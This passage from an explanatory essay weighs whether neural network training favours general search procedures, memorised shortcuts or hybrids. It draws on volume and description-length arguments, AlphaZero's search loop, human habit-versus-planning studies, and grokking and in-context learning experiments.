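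The disagreement affects the result. Suppose the resources search needs grow in proportion to the number of situations, as in *f*(*x*) = 0.05*Nx*², which matches the earlier formula at *N* = 1,000. The best *x* is then 10 whether there are ten situations or 1,000, and with 10,000 situations the budget limits *x* to about 4.5. Search still beats tuning alone when there are many situations, but adding situations no longer increases the amount of search.

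The model also leaves out the computation needed to run the search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network's limited computing power caps *x*. In a transformer, that cap comes partly from the fixed depth of the forward pass.

### How much of weight space a program fills

Wentworth supports the compression argument with a reason to expect training to favour simpler circuits. A circuit that needs fewer weights leaves more of the network's weights free to take any value, so more of the network's possible settings contain that circuit, and training is more likely to find one of them.

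Suppose each weight can take 16 values. A map search works if 1,000 particular weights have the right values, whereas a bundle of stored routes needs 1,010. Each weight that a circuit doesn't need multiplies the number of suitable settings by 16. The settings that contain the search therefore outnumber those that contain the bundle by about a trillion (16¹⁰) to one.

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* makes a similar argument about programs. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out in full, but picking a program of a fixed length at random also favours simple rules. Among all programs of 100 bits, a rule that needs only 60 bits appears in 2⁴⁰ versions, because the other 40 bits can be anything, while a rule that needs 80 appears in 2²⁰. The paper proposes that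 fitting a very large network to data roughly approximates Solomonoff induction.

Buzaglo and colleagues have proved part of this argument for wide networks without loops. They showed that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the wide network's possible settings. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), who describe the theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, regard it as an open question whether the same holds for short programs in general, and what it would mean for practical training.

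A network without loops needs a separate copy of every repeated step, so a narrow network is closer to a small circuit than to a short program. If Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture about the smallest circuits is right, a preference for small circuits could count against search. The same problem affects Jacot's result, which Ebtekar and colleagues also report, because it links a measure of the size of a network's weights to the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

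*my criticism of singular learning theory* identifies a further gap. The mathematical bound connecting simplicity to volume is only an upper bound. It implies that very complicated functions take up little of weight space, but it doesn't guarantee what Wentworth's argument needs, which is that any particular simple function takes up a lot.

Training might also fail to find circuits in proportion to their volume, because gradient descent follows slopes rather than picking settings at random. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested how much this matters in small image classifiers whose weights are all either +1 or −1. They estimated the typical accuracy on new images of networks picked at random from all those that make no errors on the training images, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

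With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical random network in their basic design classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 images, the random network reached 75.0% and gradient descent 88.5%. The gap also shrank in most of their other comparisons, though not at every step. Volume therefore seems to explain a larger share of good generalisation as the amount of data grows, but gradient descent still found better solutions than random picking did. These networks only classify small pictures, so the experiment does not show whether either method would favour a search.

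Description length is also missing from the ordinary loss. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) states the quantity that a learner would minimise if it wanted the shortest overall account of its data:

|*H*| + |*D* : *H*|

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the model, and the second is the number needed to encode the data using the model. The ordinary loss corresponds to the second term alone. Simple substitutes for the first term can fail badly. For example, a penalty on the number of weights in use would in principle allow a network to store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that suitable measures of description length exist for transformers, but notes that it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of a network's function than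 the length of a program.

Vendrov doubts the volume argument partly because he thought trained models were hard to shrink. He reasoned in 2022 that if GPT-3 had learned a compact solution, engineers should have been able to reproduce its behaviour with ten to a hundred times fewer weights, but he thought performance dropped sharply once about half the weights were removed. Another reader replied that a solution that leaves half of its directions free already fills an enormous region of weight space. The free directions may also be combinations of many weights, in which case engineers can't remove them by deleting individual weights. Both points seem right, and they make the volume argument hard to test by counting weights.

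The volume argument gives a fair reason to expect training to produce simple functions, but a much weaker reason to expect short programs that take many steps to run, such as most search programs.

### Heuristics made to order

Wentworth disputes the objection that search wastes computation. He argues that a good general method considers few candidates because it can produce its own heuristics. His main example is relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution as a guide to the original.

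If we ignore the buildings, the river and the one-way streets in route-finding, the shortest route is a straight line, which is easy to measure. For each junction, a search such as A\* adds the distance already covered to the straight-line distance remaining, and it explores the junction with the lowest total first.

Suppose the search is for the shortest route from the station to the hospital, and there are two ways to leave the station. Junction A is 300 metres away and 900 metres from the hospital in a straight line, which gives an estimate of 1,200 metres. Junction B is 200 metres away and 1,400 metres from the hospital, which gives 1,600, so the search explores A first. But the only road onward from A runs 700 metres to junction C, which is still 800 metres from the hospital. That raises the estimate to 300 + 700 + 800, or 1,800 metres, so the search explores B next. No real route is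 shorter than its straight-line estimate, so the search can stop without listing every possible journey once it has found a complete route that is no longer than any remaining estimate.

The same method works for problems unrelated to roads. The shopper who starts from a free slot in the calendar also relaxes a problem, by ignoring every constraint except time. Wentworth argues that such heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is as helpful for finding the library as the hospital, and a shortage of free time affects almost any plan. A network could therefore contain a lot of specialised knowledge about its environment and still use it through one general procedure.

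Wentworth also argues from recursion. Planning a route to the hospital includes smaller problems of the same kind, such as reaching the bridge, so even training on a single destination somewhat favours a procedure that works for others. Vendrov found the argument from relaxation strong, but thought the argument from recursion applied mainly to networks that can run the same weights repeatedly, which an ordinary transformer cannot do within a forward pass.

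### Paying off while half-built

Training might never produce a search procedure, even if a complete one would be the best use of the network's weights, because gradient descent follows improvements and a partly formed search may not bring any. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem as "reachability".

The illustrative formula 50*x*² hides this problem because it means the first small amount of search requires almost no bits. Suppose any search also requires an initial 2,000 bits. With 100 situations, the best available search then gives about 80 bits per situation, worse than the 100 from tuning alone. With 1,000 situations, it gives 13, compared with 10 from tuning alone. The two are equal at about 630 situations. But even with 1,000 situations, gradient descent would have to put the first 2,000 bits into parts that do nothing yet.

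The strongest reply is that each part may be useful on its own. A representation of which streets meet at which junctions helps a model predict a sentence about two neighbouring shops. An estimate of distance helps it choose a sensible first turn, and a circuit that looks one step ahead already does better than one that doesn't look ahead. Training can therefore strengthen each part separately, leaving only a small step to a working search. The link-following circuit that Ye and colleagues studied grows in this way, because a single layer already gives correct answers for junctions that are close together.

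Predicting human text may be another use for the parts of a general procedure. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about people, who often optimise, could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimising. A model can better predict the next line of someone's travel plans if it can represent where the person wants to go and what the options are. A participant in the forum discussion found this most plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as writing fiction, but called the argument speculative.

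Larger networks can contain a wider range of algorithms, which should make it more likely that training can reach one that performs search. But Hubinger and colleagues also list limited size among their reasons to expect compression, since a small network has to fit what it learns into fewer weights. Increasing a network's size therefore also reduces its need for search.

### Whether heuristics run out

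The reader who disputed how many resources search needs also doubted that search is necessary, arguing that a very large set of heuristics could play chess well with enough capacity and training. The reader predicted that even if a network did something like a tree search, a larger one trained the same way might stop doing so. One author replied that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, well below its full strength. The author also suspected that AlphaZero's network already did some searching internally.

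Another participant proposed a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a code that changes unpredictably if even one letter of the input changes. After ten turns, the first player wins if the code begins with a 1. A player can't tell from the current string who is ahead, and so has to work through the possible continuations. If the game always starts from an empty string, a player can play perfectly using a table of the 1,023 positions in which someone has to move. If it starts from a random string, the table would need new entries for every start.

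The defender of heuristics accepted the example but limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, while admitting to having no definition of "realistic". The hash game has no shared structure, as the toy model assumes. Real towns have main roads and bridges that serve thousands of journeys, so a few good heuristics work for many of them. Most of what people write about is probably more like the town, which weakens the diversity argument for ordinary text. It weakens the argument less for mathematics or programming, where a small change to a problem can alter the whole solution.

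Extra room for heuristics also helps less than it might seem to, because a table of whole sequences grows exponentially with their length. If each step has six options, a model needs six times the storage to handle problems one step longer, unless it finds structure that the sequences share.

A general procedure can also fail on new problems. The same critic pointed out that search generalises well only if the system has accurate information about which options are available, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero was given the exact rules of its games, whereas a language model has to learn how the world works from text. If it learns something false, its search can produce wrong answers, just as a route planner can give wrong directions if its map shows a bridge in the wrong place.

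## The case that trained models end up with both

People who expect a trained model to combine stored answers with a general procedure have three different combinations in mind. The first is a division of labour, in which the model uses stored answers for familiar cases and a general procedure for new ones, much as a driver who knows a town looks at a map only for an unfamiliar address. The second is composition, in which many small heuristics use one another's outputs and together amount to general reasoning. The third is mutual support, in which search finds good answers, training stores them, and the stored answers guide a deeper search.

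### Stored responses for familiar cases

Millidge tentatively forecasts a hybrid that is mainly amortised, which comes closest to a division of labour. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* bases this forecast on how much computation stored solutions save and on how people seem to work. People rely almost entirely on stored responses when a task is familiar or they have too much else to think about, but they can plan when a task is new and hard. They shift between stored responses and planning as the task demands, whereas programs such as AlphaGo combine the two in a fixed arrangement.

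A transformer could divide the work without a component that chooses between methods, because all its circuits add to the same running total. Suppose the search always contributes 2 in favour of the correct turn. The stored route contributes 6 on a familiar journey and nothing on a new one. The earlier formula for two circuits that share an output then gives these probabilities:

| Request | Stored route | Search | Probability of the correct turn |
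|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar journey | +6 | +2 | 0.9997 |
| New journey | 0 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Familiar journey after the bridge closes | −6 | +2 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the search has found the detour, but the stored route still determines the answer. This model would send people to the closed bridge on the most common journey and around it on rare ones. A model with only stored routes would fail on both kinds of journey, and a model with only a search would succeed on both, so neither pure position predicts this pattern. Training could teach the model to suppress the stored route when a prompt mentions a closure, but only if such prompts come up often enough.

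Compression may also favour a division of labour. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained an agent made of two networks. A default network proposes an action, and a control network can override it. Training maximises

*R* − λ[*L*(π₀) + *L*(π | π₀)]

Here *R* is the reward, *L*(π₀) is the description length of the default behaviour, and *L*(π | π₀) is the extra information needed to describe what the agent actually does. The number λ sets how much description length counts against reward. The agent therefore does best when a simple default covers most situations and the control network changes the behaviour only where that default would fail.

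In one task, a cue indicated which of two places on a grid the agent should go to, and one place came up more often. The complete agent could reach either. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent place, because the default network had learned to ignore the cue. The experiment shows how two networks can divide the work, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce such a division, since the researchers built the two networks and the penalty into the design.

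### Habit and planning in people

Psychologists have tried to measure the same mixture in human choices. They call habit "model-free", because it repeats actions that were rewarded before, and planning "model-based", because it uses a model of what each action leads to.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave 17 people a two-step task. On each of 201 trials, each person first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. The person then chose between two options on that screen, each with a slowly changing chance of paying out money.

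Suppose someone picks symbol A, lands on the screen that usually follows symbol B, and wins. A person acting from habit will tend to pick A again, because A was followed by a reward. A planner will lean towards B, because B is more likely to lead back to that screen. If the win raises the estimated chance of a payout there from 50% to 60%, the expected value of A rises by 3 percentage points and that of B by 7.

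The choices showed both patterns. As a group, people tended to repeat a first choice that had been rewarded, but the effect of a reward also depended on whether they had reached it by the common or the rare route. Fourteen people showed clear signs of habit and 10 showed clear signs of planning, with seven people counted in both groups. A model that mixed the two fitted the choices better than either alone, with a median weight of 61% on habit and 39% on planning. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* lists many later human studies in which a mixture also fitted best.

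The fitted percentages are less reliable than they look. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple habit. Many participants misunderstood the task, and someone who only plans, but with a wrong model of the task, can appear to mix planning and habit. Conversely, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that some model-free strategies can look like planning.

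Brain scans from the original experiment also complicate the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers associate with habit learning, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in proportions that matched each person's behaviour. Daw and colleagues had expected it to follow the model-free predictions alone, and they took the result as a sign that the two systems are more integrated.

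People can also decide how long to think, which makes them an imperfect guide to transformers. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games. They used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. Players thought longer where the improvement was larger, and this tendency was stronger in better players. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, found that people tend to begin with a plan only as deep as the problem requires. An ordinary transformer has a fixed depth, so it can vary its effort in this way only by writing out more reasoning.

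### General reasoning made of heuristics

Some researchers think the contrast between heuristics and general reasoning is misleading, because a network could build general reasoning out of heuristics. The heuristics hypothesis, often summed up as "a bag of heuristics is all there is", describes each layer of a network as many simple functions whose outputs later layers use. Here "heuristic" means more than a rule of thumb. It covers almost any small operation, including adding two numbers, looking up the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and combining evidence of a dog's ears and snout.

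On this view, a network generalises when it combines its heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Suppose one heuristic gives the route from the station to the bridge and another the route from the bridge to the market. The network can then direct someone from the station to the market even if no training example covered the whole journey. The hypothesis is also compatible with search. One heuristic could propose the next junction, another could estimate the remaining distance, and a third could compare the results.

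That flexibility is also the hypothesis's main weakness. Any computation can be described as a collection of simple functions if there are enough of them, so the hypothesis is compatible with every possible behaviour. Its proponent concedes this but expects people to be able to understand the heuristics and how they fit together. A critic replied that people can easily understand a logic gate but not a computer made of billions of them. The critic suggested adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others, pass on at most 30 bits and serve fewer than five purposes. The proponent preferred to do more experiments before committing to such numbers.

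If the model composes heuristics with limits of that kind, damaging the heuristic for the leg from the station to the bridge should spoil every journey that includes this leg, new or old, and no others. If the model stored whole journeys, damaging one entry would affect only one journey. If it ran a single search procedure everywhere, damaging that procedure would affect every journey in the town.

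Test scores are less informative. For example, shift ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in practice, while a shift of 1 takes the least work. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it was unusually good at a shift of 13, as we would expect if it had stored answers. It also did better on a shift of 1 than the rarity of that cipher would suggest, which is consistent with a step-by-step procedure. These results suggest that GPT-4 had both, but its advantage on short shifts could also come from a heuristic that moves a letter along by one place and that the model can repeat only a few times before it makes a mistake. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell whether it used this heuristic or a general procedure.

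### Search and storage improving each other

Engineers have built a working example of mutual support. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win. Training repeats the following loop:

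1. **Search.** The program explores 1,600 possible continuations from the current position. At each point it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. *U* is a bonus that is larger for moves the network considers likely and shrinks each time the search tries them.
2. **Play.** The program counts how often the search tried each move, converts the counts into probabilities π, and uses these to choose its move.
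3. **Score.** At the end of the game, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. **Store.** Gradient descent adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
5. **Repeat.** The updated network guides the searches in the next batch of games.

The loss for step 4 is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves and the last term penalises large weights.

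Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In 1,600 attempts, the search tries them 400, 1,120 and 80 times, because the second leads to better positions. Those shares of the attempts, 25%, 70% and 5%, become the new training targets. After training, the network gives the second move the highest probability before any search begins. The next search can spend more of its 1,600 attempts on what follows that move, and so look further ahead.

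Search and storage each supply something the other lacks. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search plans from a single position and learns nothing that carries over to others, whereas a network generalises across positions. The loop can still stall. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which describes a similar method, learning speed depends on how much better the search plays than the network and how closely the network can learn to imitate it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that search improves play only while the network's estimates of who is winning are accurate enough.

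After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues tested the network with and without its search. They used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that used search and had beaten the European champion. Training had therefore stored a great deal of skill in the network. With search, the program scored 5,185, so that skill had not made search redundant.

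AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the leading program, Stockfish. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games it played against Stockfish, which suggests that good stored guidance can make up for a much smaller search.

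Mutual support and a division of labour make opposite predictions about practice. If stored responses take over familiar work, experience should reduce planning. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts this for people, with search becoming gradually shallower as stored estimates improve. If stored responses guide search, experience should make it deeper. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that people planned further ahead in a board game as they gained expertise. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* is consistent with this, concluding that people rely on quick, shallow simulation in games they have never played.

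The two predictions may hold for different kinds of task. When a task repeats the same few choices, a stored answer can replace the search. A board game keeps producing new positions, so a player's stored knowledge is more useful for guiding the search. Most training text probably contains both kinds of task.

AlphaZero is a weaker precedent for language models because its engineers wrote the search, so training never had to discover it and could not remove it. A model trained to predict text can learn from answers that people worked out, but it has no search to improve on them unless one develops inside the network or in its written reasoning.

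### Which computation controls new problems

The most serious objection to the hybrid view is that it is almost impossible to refute. Any large network stores some facts and handles some new cases, as people who hold either pure position can accept. The hybrid view is informative about goal-directed computation only if it specifies what controls the model's behaviour on new problems.

A defender of the hybrid view can answer that the general procedure handles new problems, except those that only look familiar. Suppose a driver has memorised some routes and can also plan new ones. No memorised route matches a new address, so the driver plans. A familiar journey strongly triggers a memorised route even when a bridge on it has closed. A test of the hybrid view should therefore include both kinds of problem, because a model could solve one kind and fail on the other.

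A model may compose heuristics without a separate controller. If the heuristics active on a new problem together carry out goal-directed computation, the model is planning, even if each heuristic is simple.

If memorisation and reasoning support each other, both control the answer, and removing either should make new problems harder. Under a division of labour, the model should still be able to solve new problems without its memorised solutions. Removing a computation is also better evidence than fitting a percentage to the model's behaviour, because a system that plans from wrong information can easily look as if it is acting from habit. AlphaGo Zero's developers could switch its search off. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the search, and they could easily miss it if they looked only at tasks the model already knows well.

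## When a general circuit costs less than memorising

Arguments that training favours shortcuts and arguments that it favours general procedures both depend on which kind of circuit needs less weight. On small tasks with exact answers, researchers can measure this and check whether training ends up with the circuit that needs less.

### Grokking

Much of this work uses modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 makes 7, and there are 12,769 possible sums. Researchers train a small network on some of these sums, repeating them thousands of times, and test it on the rest.

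In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that a network can get all its training sums right but fail on new ones, then become almost perfect on the new ones after much more training. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues later found that such networks end up treating numbers as angles and adding them using trigonometry, a method that also works for sums the network has never seen.

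The late change is surprising because the loss on the training sums is already close to zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Training then minimises

prediction loss + (*c*/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Larger weights produce larger logits and so more confident answers. The prediction loss therefore tends to increase the size of the weights, while weight decay reduces it.

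Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can keep the logits equally large with a smaller total parameter norm by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Accuracy on unseen sums then rises, although the network's answers on the training data barely change.

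On this account, grokking requires that a network can fit its training data with either a memorising or a general circuit, and that the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one for each circuit, where training could adjust the strength of each table. With all three conditions met, the simulation reproduced the delayed improvement on new cases. When they made the general table less efficient than the memorising one, its strength never grew. When both tables were equally quick to learn, performance on new cases improved immediately.

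They also proved that whether the less efficient circuit shrinks or vanishes depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. In the earlier calculation, where a shortcut supplied four fifths of the score, output grew in proportion to the weights, so the most efficient arrangement was a mixture. In a simple three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight, so the most efficient arrangement uses only the more efficient circuit.

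### The critical dataset size

When a sum is added to the training data, the general circuit needs no extra weight because it already gives the right answer. A memorising circuit will almost certainly get the new sum wrong, so training has to use more weight to store it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 600 to reach a given level of confidence, and that the memorising circuit needs 0.5 for each sum it stores.

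| Training sums | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general circuit | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 600 | Memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 600 | General |

The critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient, is 1,200 sums in this example. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays the same. Weight decay should therefore affect how quickly a network moves to the circuit with the smaller penalty, but not which circuit that is.

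Varma and colleagues measured separately the parameter norm that memorising and general networks need to reach a given logit. For the memorising networks, they trained one-layer transformers on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. They obtained almost purely general networks by training on large sets of correct sums and checking that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method. As the training set grew, only the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logit. The norm needed also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

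The theory also predicted that training could reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until the networks answered them perfectly, then continued training on only a subset. The networks stayed accurate on the sums left out if the subset was large enough, but below a certain size, accuracy on those sums fell sharply to almost zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The drop came at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, and they found the same pattern in many other tasks.

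Ungrokking shows that training can remove a general procedure that works perfectly, once so few examples remain that memorising the answers is more efficient. This second stage of training included no new or contradictory examples. A model that could plan journeys all over town could similarly lose its map search if further training covered only a dozen routes.

The theory allows a network trained near the critical dataset size to end up with either one dominant circuit or a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 networks ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums, including one that reached 83%. They call this semi-grokking. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised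 fully. A lasting mixture of the two circuits is therefore possible, but it was rare even near the critical size.

### Weight decay and the speed of learning

Grokking can also happen without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that gradient descent also favours general circuits in other ways. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their parameter norm kept rising, so grokking doesn't require the norm to shrink. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay after a network had grokked a task with nested brackets lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. But *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that generalised without weight decay, then stopped generalising after very long training on the same data. Weight decay seems to be one of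 several things that favour the general circuit.

The amount of training data strongly affects how soon a network generalises. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks without attention on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. Doubling the share of problems used for training made networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner.

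Nearly all of Kataria's networks generalised when weight decay was strong, but fewer than 60% did at the weakest setting. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below a critical strength of weight decay, which would contradict the idea that weight decay affects only how quickly networks generalise. But some networks with weak weight decay did generalise, and the others might have done so if training had continued past 150,000 steps.

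Efficiency also doesn't determine which circuit appears first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division and found that many generalised without delay, even though they had enough capacity to memorise the training data. To explain this, Song and Ye separately measured how long each size of network took to learn the real task and to memorise an equal amount of random data.

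Larger networks took less time both to memorise and to learn the general circuit, but memorising sped up more. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than learning the general circuit. Across ten versions of the task, ranking by the predicted size gave almost the same order as ranking by the observed size, although the predictions were typically about 48% too high. A larger network can therefore go through a memorising phase that a smaller one skips, and then learn the same general circuit.

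Some networks fail to generalise even after long training. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 10.6 million parameters trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% accuracy on the kinds of problem it had seen, but solved none of 40 held-out combinations involving 5 and 7. This was a single run, and the held-out problems were a systematic gap in the training data, which may make them harder to generalise to than problems held out at random.

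### Memorising tasks instead of answers

In grokking, the memorising and general circuits can both fit the training data perfectly, so their prediction losses are almost the same. But in some experiments on in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, memorising gives better predictions, so the prediction loss favours it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers in three settings:

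- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with a fixed mix of coloured balls. The model sees a series of draws and predicts the next colour.
- **Linear regression.** Each task is a hidden linear rule. The model sees inputs with slightly noisy outputs and predicts the output for another input.
- **Classification.** Each task is an item with one of two labels. The model sees a list of slightly distorted items with their labels, and then has to label one that has already appeared in the list.

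Task diversity is the number of different tasks in training. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the trained models with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes every prompt comes from one of the training tasks and identifies which ones fit the prompt. The generalising predictor assumes only that the task comes from the same broad range as the training tasks.

For example, suppose training used just two urns of red and blue balls, one with 80% red and one with 20%. After drawing red, red and blue from the first urn, the memorising predictor gives red a 68% chance on the next draw. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts and gives 60%. The true figure is 80%, so memorising helps. But if the balls come from a new urn with 60% red, and 60 of the first 100 draws are red, the memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the first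 urn and predicts about 80%, while the generalising predictor gives very close to 60%.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat a trained model as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^−η), where

η = γ*N*^(1−α) [*L*(gen) − *L*(mem)] − ln 2 · [*K*(mem)^β − *K*(gen)^β]

- *N* is the number of training steps.
- *L*(gen) and *L*(mem) are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks.
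- *K*(gen) and *K*(mem) are their complexities. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and taking the smallest file.
- α, β and γ are constants fitted to the trained models. They control how quickly evidence builds up and how heavily complexity counts.

The first term, the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, counts for more as training goes on, while the second, its extra complexity, stays fixed. Early on, complexity dominates and the model behaves like the generalising predictor. Later, the advantage in loss can outweigh the complexity, and the model switches to memorising. Earlier experiments had found this reversal.

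Greater task diversity delays the switch in two ways. The memorising predictor has to store more tasks, which raises *K*(mem). It also gains less from them, because a large collection of urns covers the range of possible mixes almost as well as the generalising predictor does. The switch comes when η = 0, at

*N*\* = (ln 2 · [*K*(mem)^β − *K*(gen)^β] / (γ[*L*(gen) − *L*(mem)]))^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α is 0.5, so the final exponent is 2. If a more diverse training set doubles the complexity term, the switch takes four times as long to come, or 16 times as long if the advantage in loss also halves. In the urn experiments, the delay did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

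The formula has only three fitted constants, but it predicted the models' outputs well, including in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting. On average across many variations of the experiments, it explained 97% of the variance in linear regression and matched 92% of the models' classifications. For urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

The formula describes behaviour on the training tasks but does not show which circuits produce it. Compressed file size is also a rough measure of how hard a circuit is to build, and the fitted value of β has to compensate for the mismatch. β fell as networks became wider, so complexity had less influence and the wider networks memorised more.

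These results match the grokking finding that memorising becomes less efficient as the training data becomes more varied, but the two methods appear in the opposite order. In grokking, the memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn, and is then replaced by the more efficient general circuit. The models in these experiments start with the general method, which is simpler, and later switch to memorising because it predicts the training tasks better.

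### Two thresholds of diversity

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the circuits behind a similar switch. It uses Markov chains, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain is like a resident who walks between ten squares in the town, with their own fixed chances of going from one square to another. The network is given one resident's trail so far and predicts the next square.

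A network can memorise the habits of every resident in the training data, work out who made the trail, and look up what that person tends to do next. The general method looks back through the trail for earlier visits to the current square and counts where the person went afterwards. Gibson and colleagues traced this method to a pair of attention heads like the pair that continues a pattern from earlier in a prompt. All the networks first learned a crude version that counts visits to each square and ignores the current location. What happened next depended on the number of chains:

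| Chains in training | Later behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorises the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The network learns the general method, then memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | The network learns the general method and keeps it |

The lower threshold depends on whether the network forms the general circuit faster than it memorises. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed the general circuit quickly or didn't form it at all.

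Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned each circuit. When they slowed learning in part of the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier for the network by giving it each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. Because the first change affected only the gradients and not the architecture, it is strong evidence that learning speed sets this threshold.

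The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity, but the evidence is less direct because no experiment can show that a network will never memorise. With more chains, networks used the general method for longer before memorising took over, and the trend suggested that this delay would become unlimited at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains that networks had memorised, was about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into a prediction reduced the threshold by a factor of ten.

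This helps with a disagreement about whether high diversity permanently protects the general method. Raventós and colleagues argued that, with enough tasks, longer training only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity. They agree that the delay before memorising could become infinite if the two predictors gave nearly the same answers, because memorising would then bring no benefit. Gibson and colleagues add another possible reason, that the network runs out of room.

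Their simplified memorising circuit could also generalise. When it was trained on very many chains and its summary of a trail could hold about 100 numbers, enough for all the probabilities of moving between ten squares, it began to infer new residents' habits from that summary. The same arrangement of parts can therefore store tasks or work out new ones, depending on what it learns in training.

### How much a model can store

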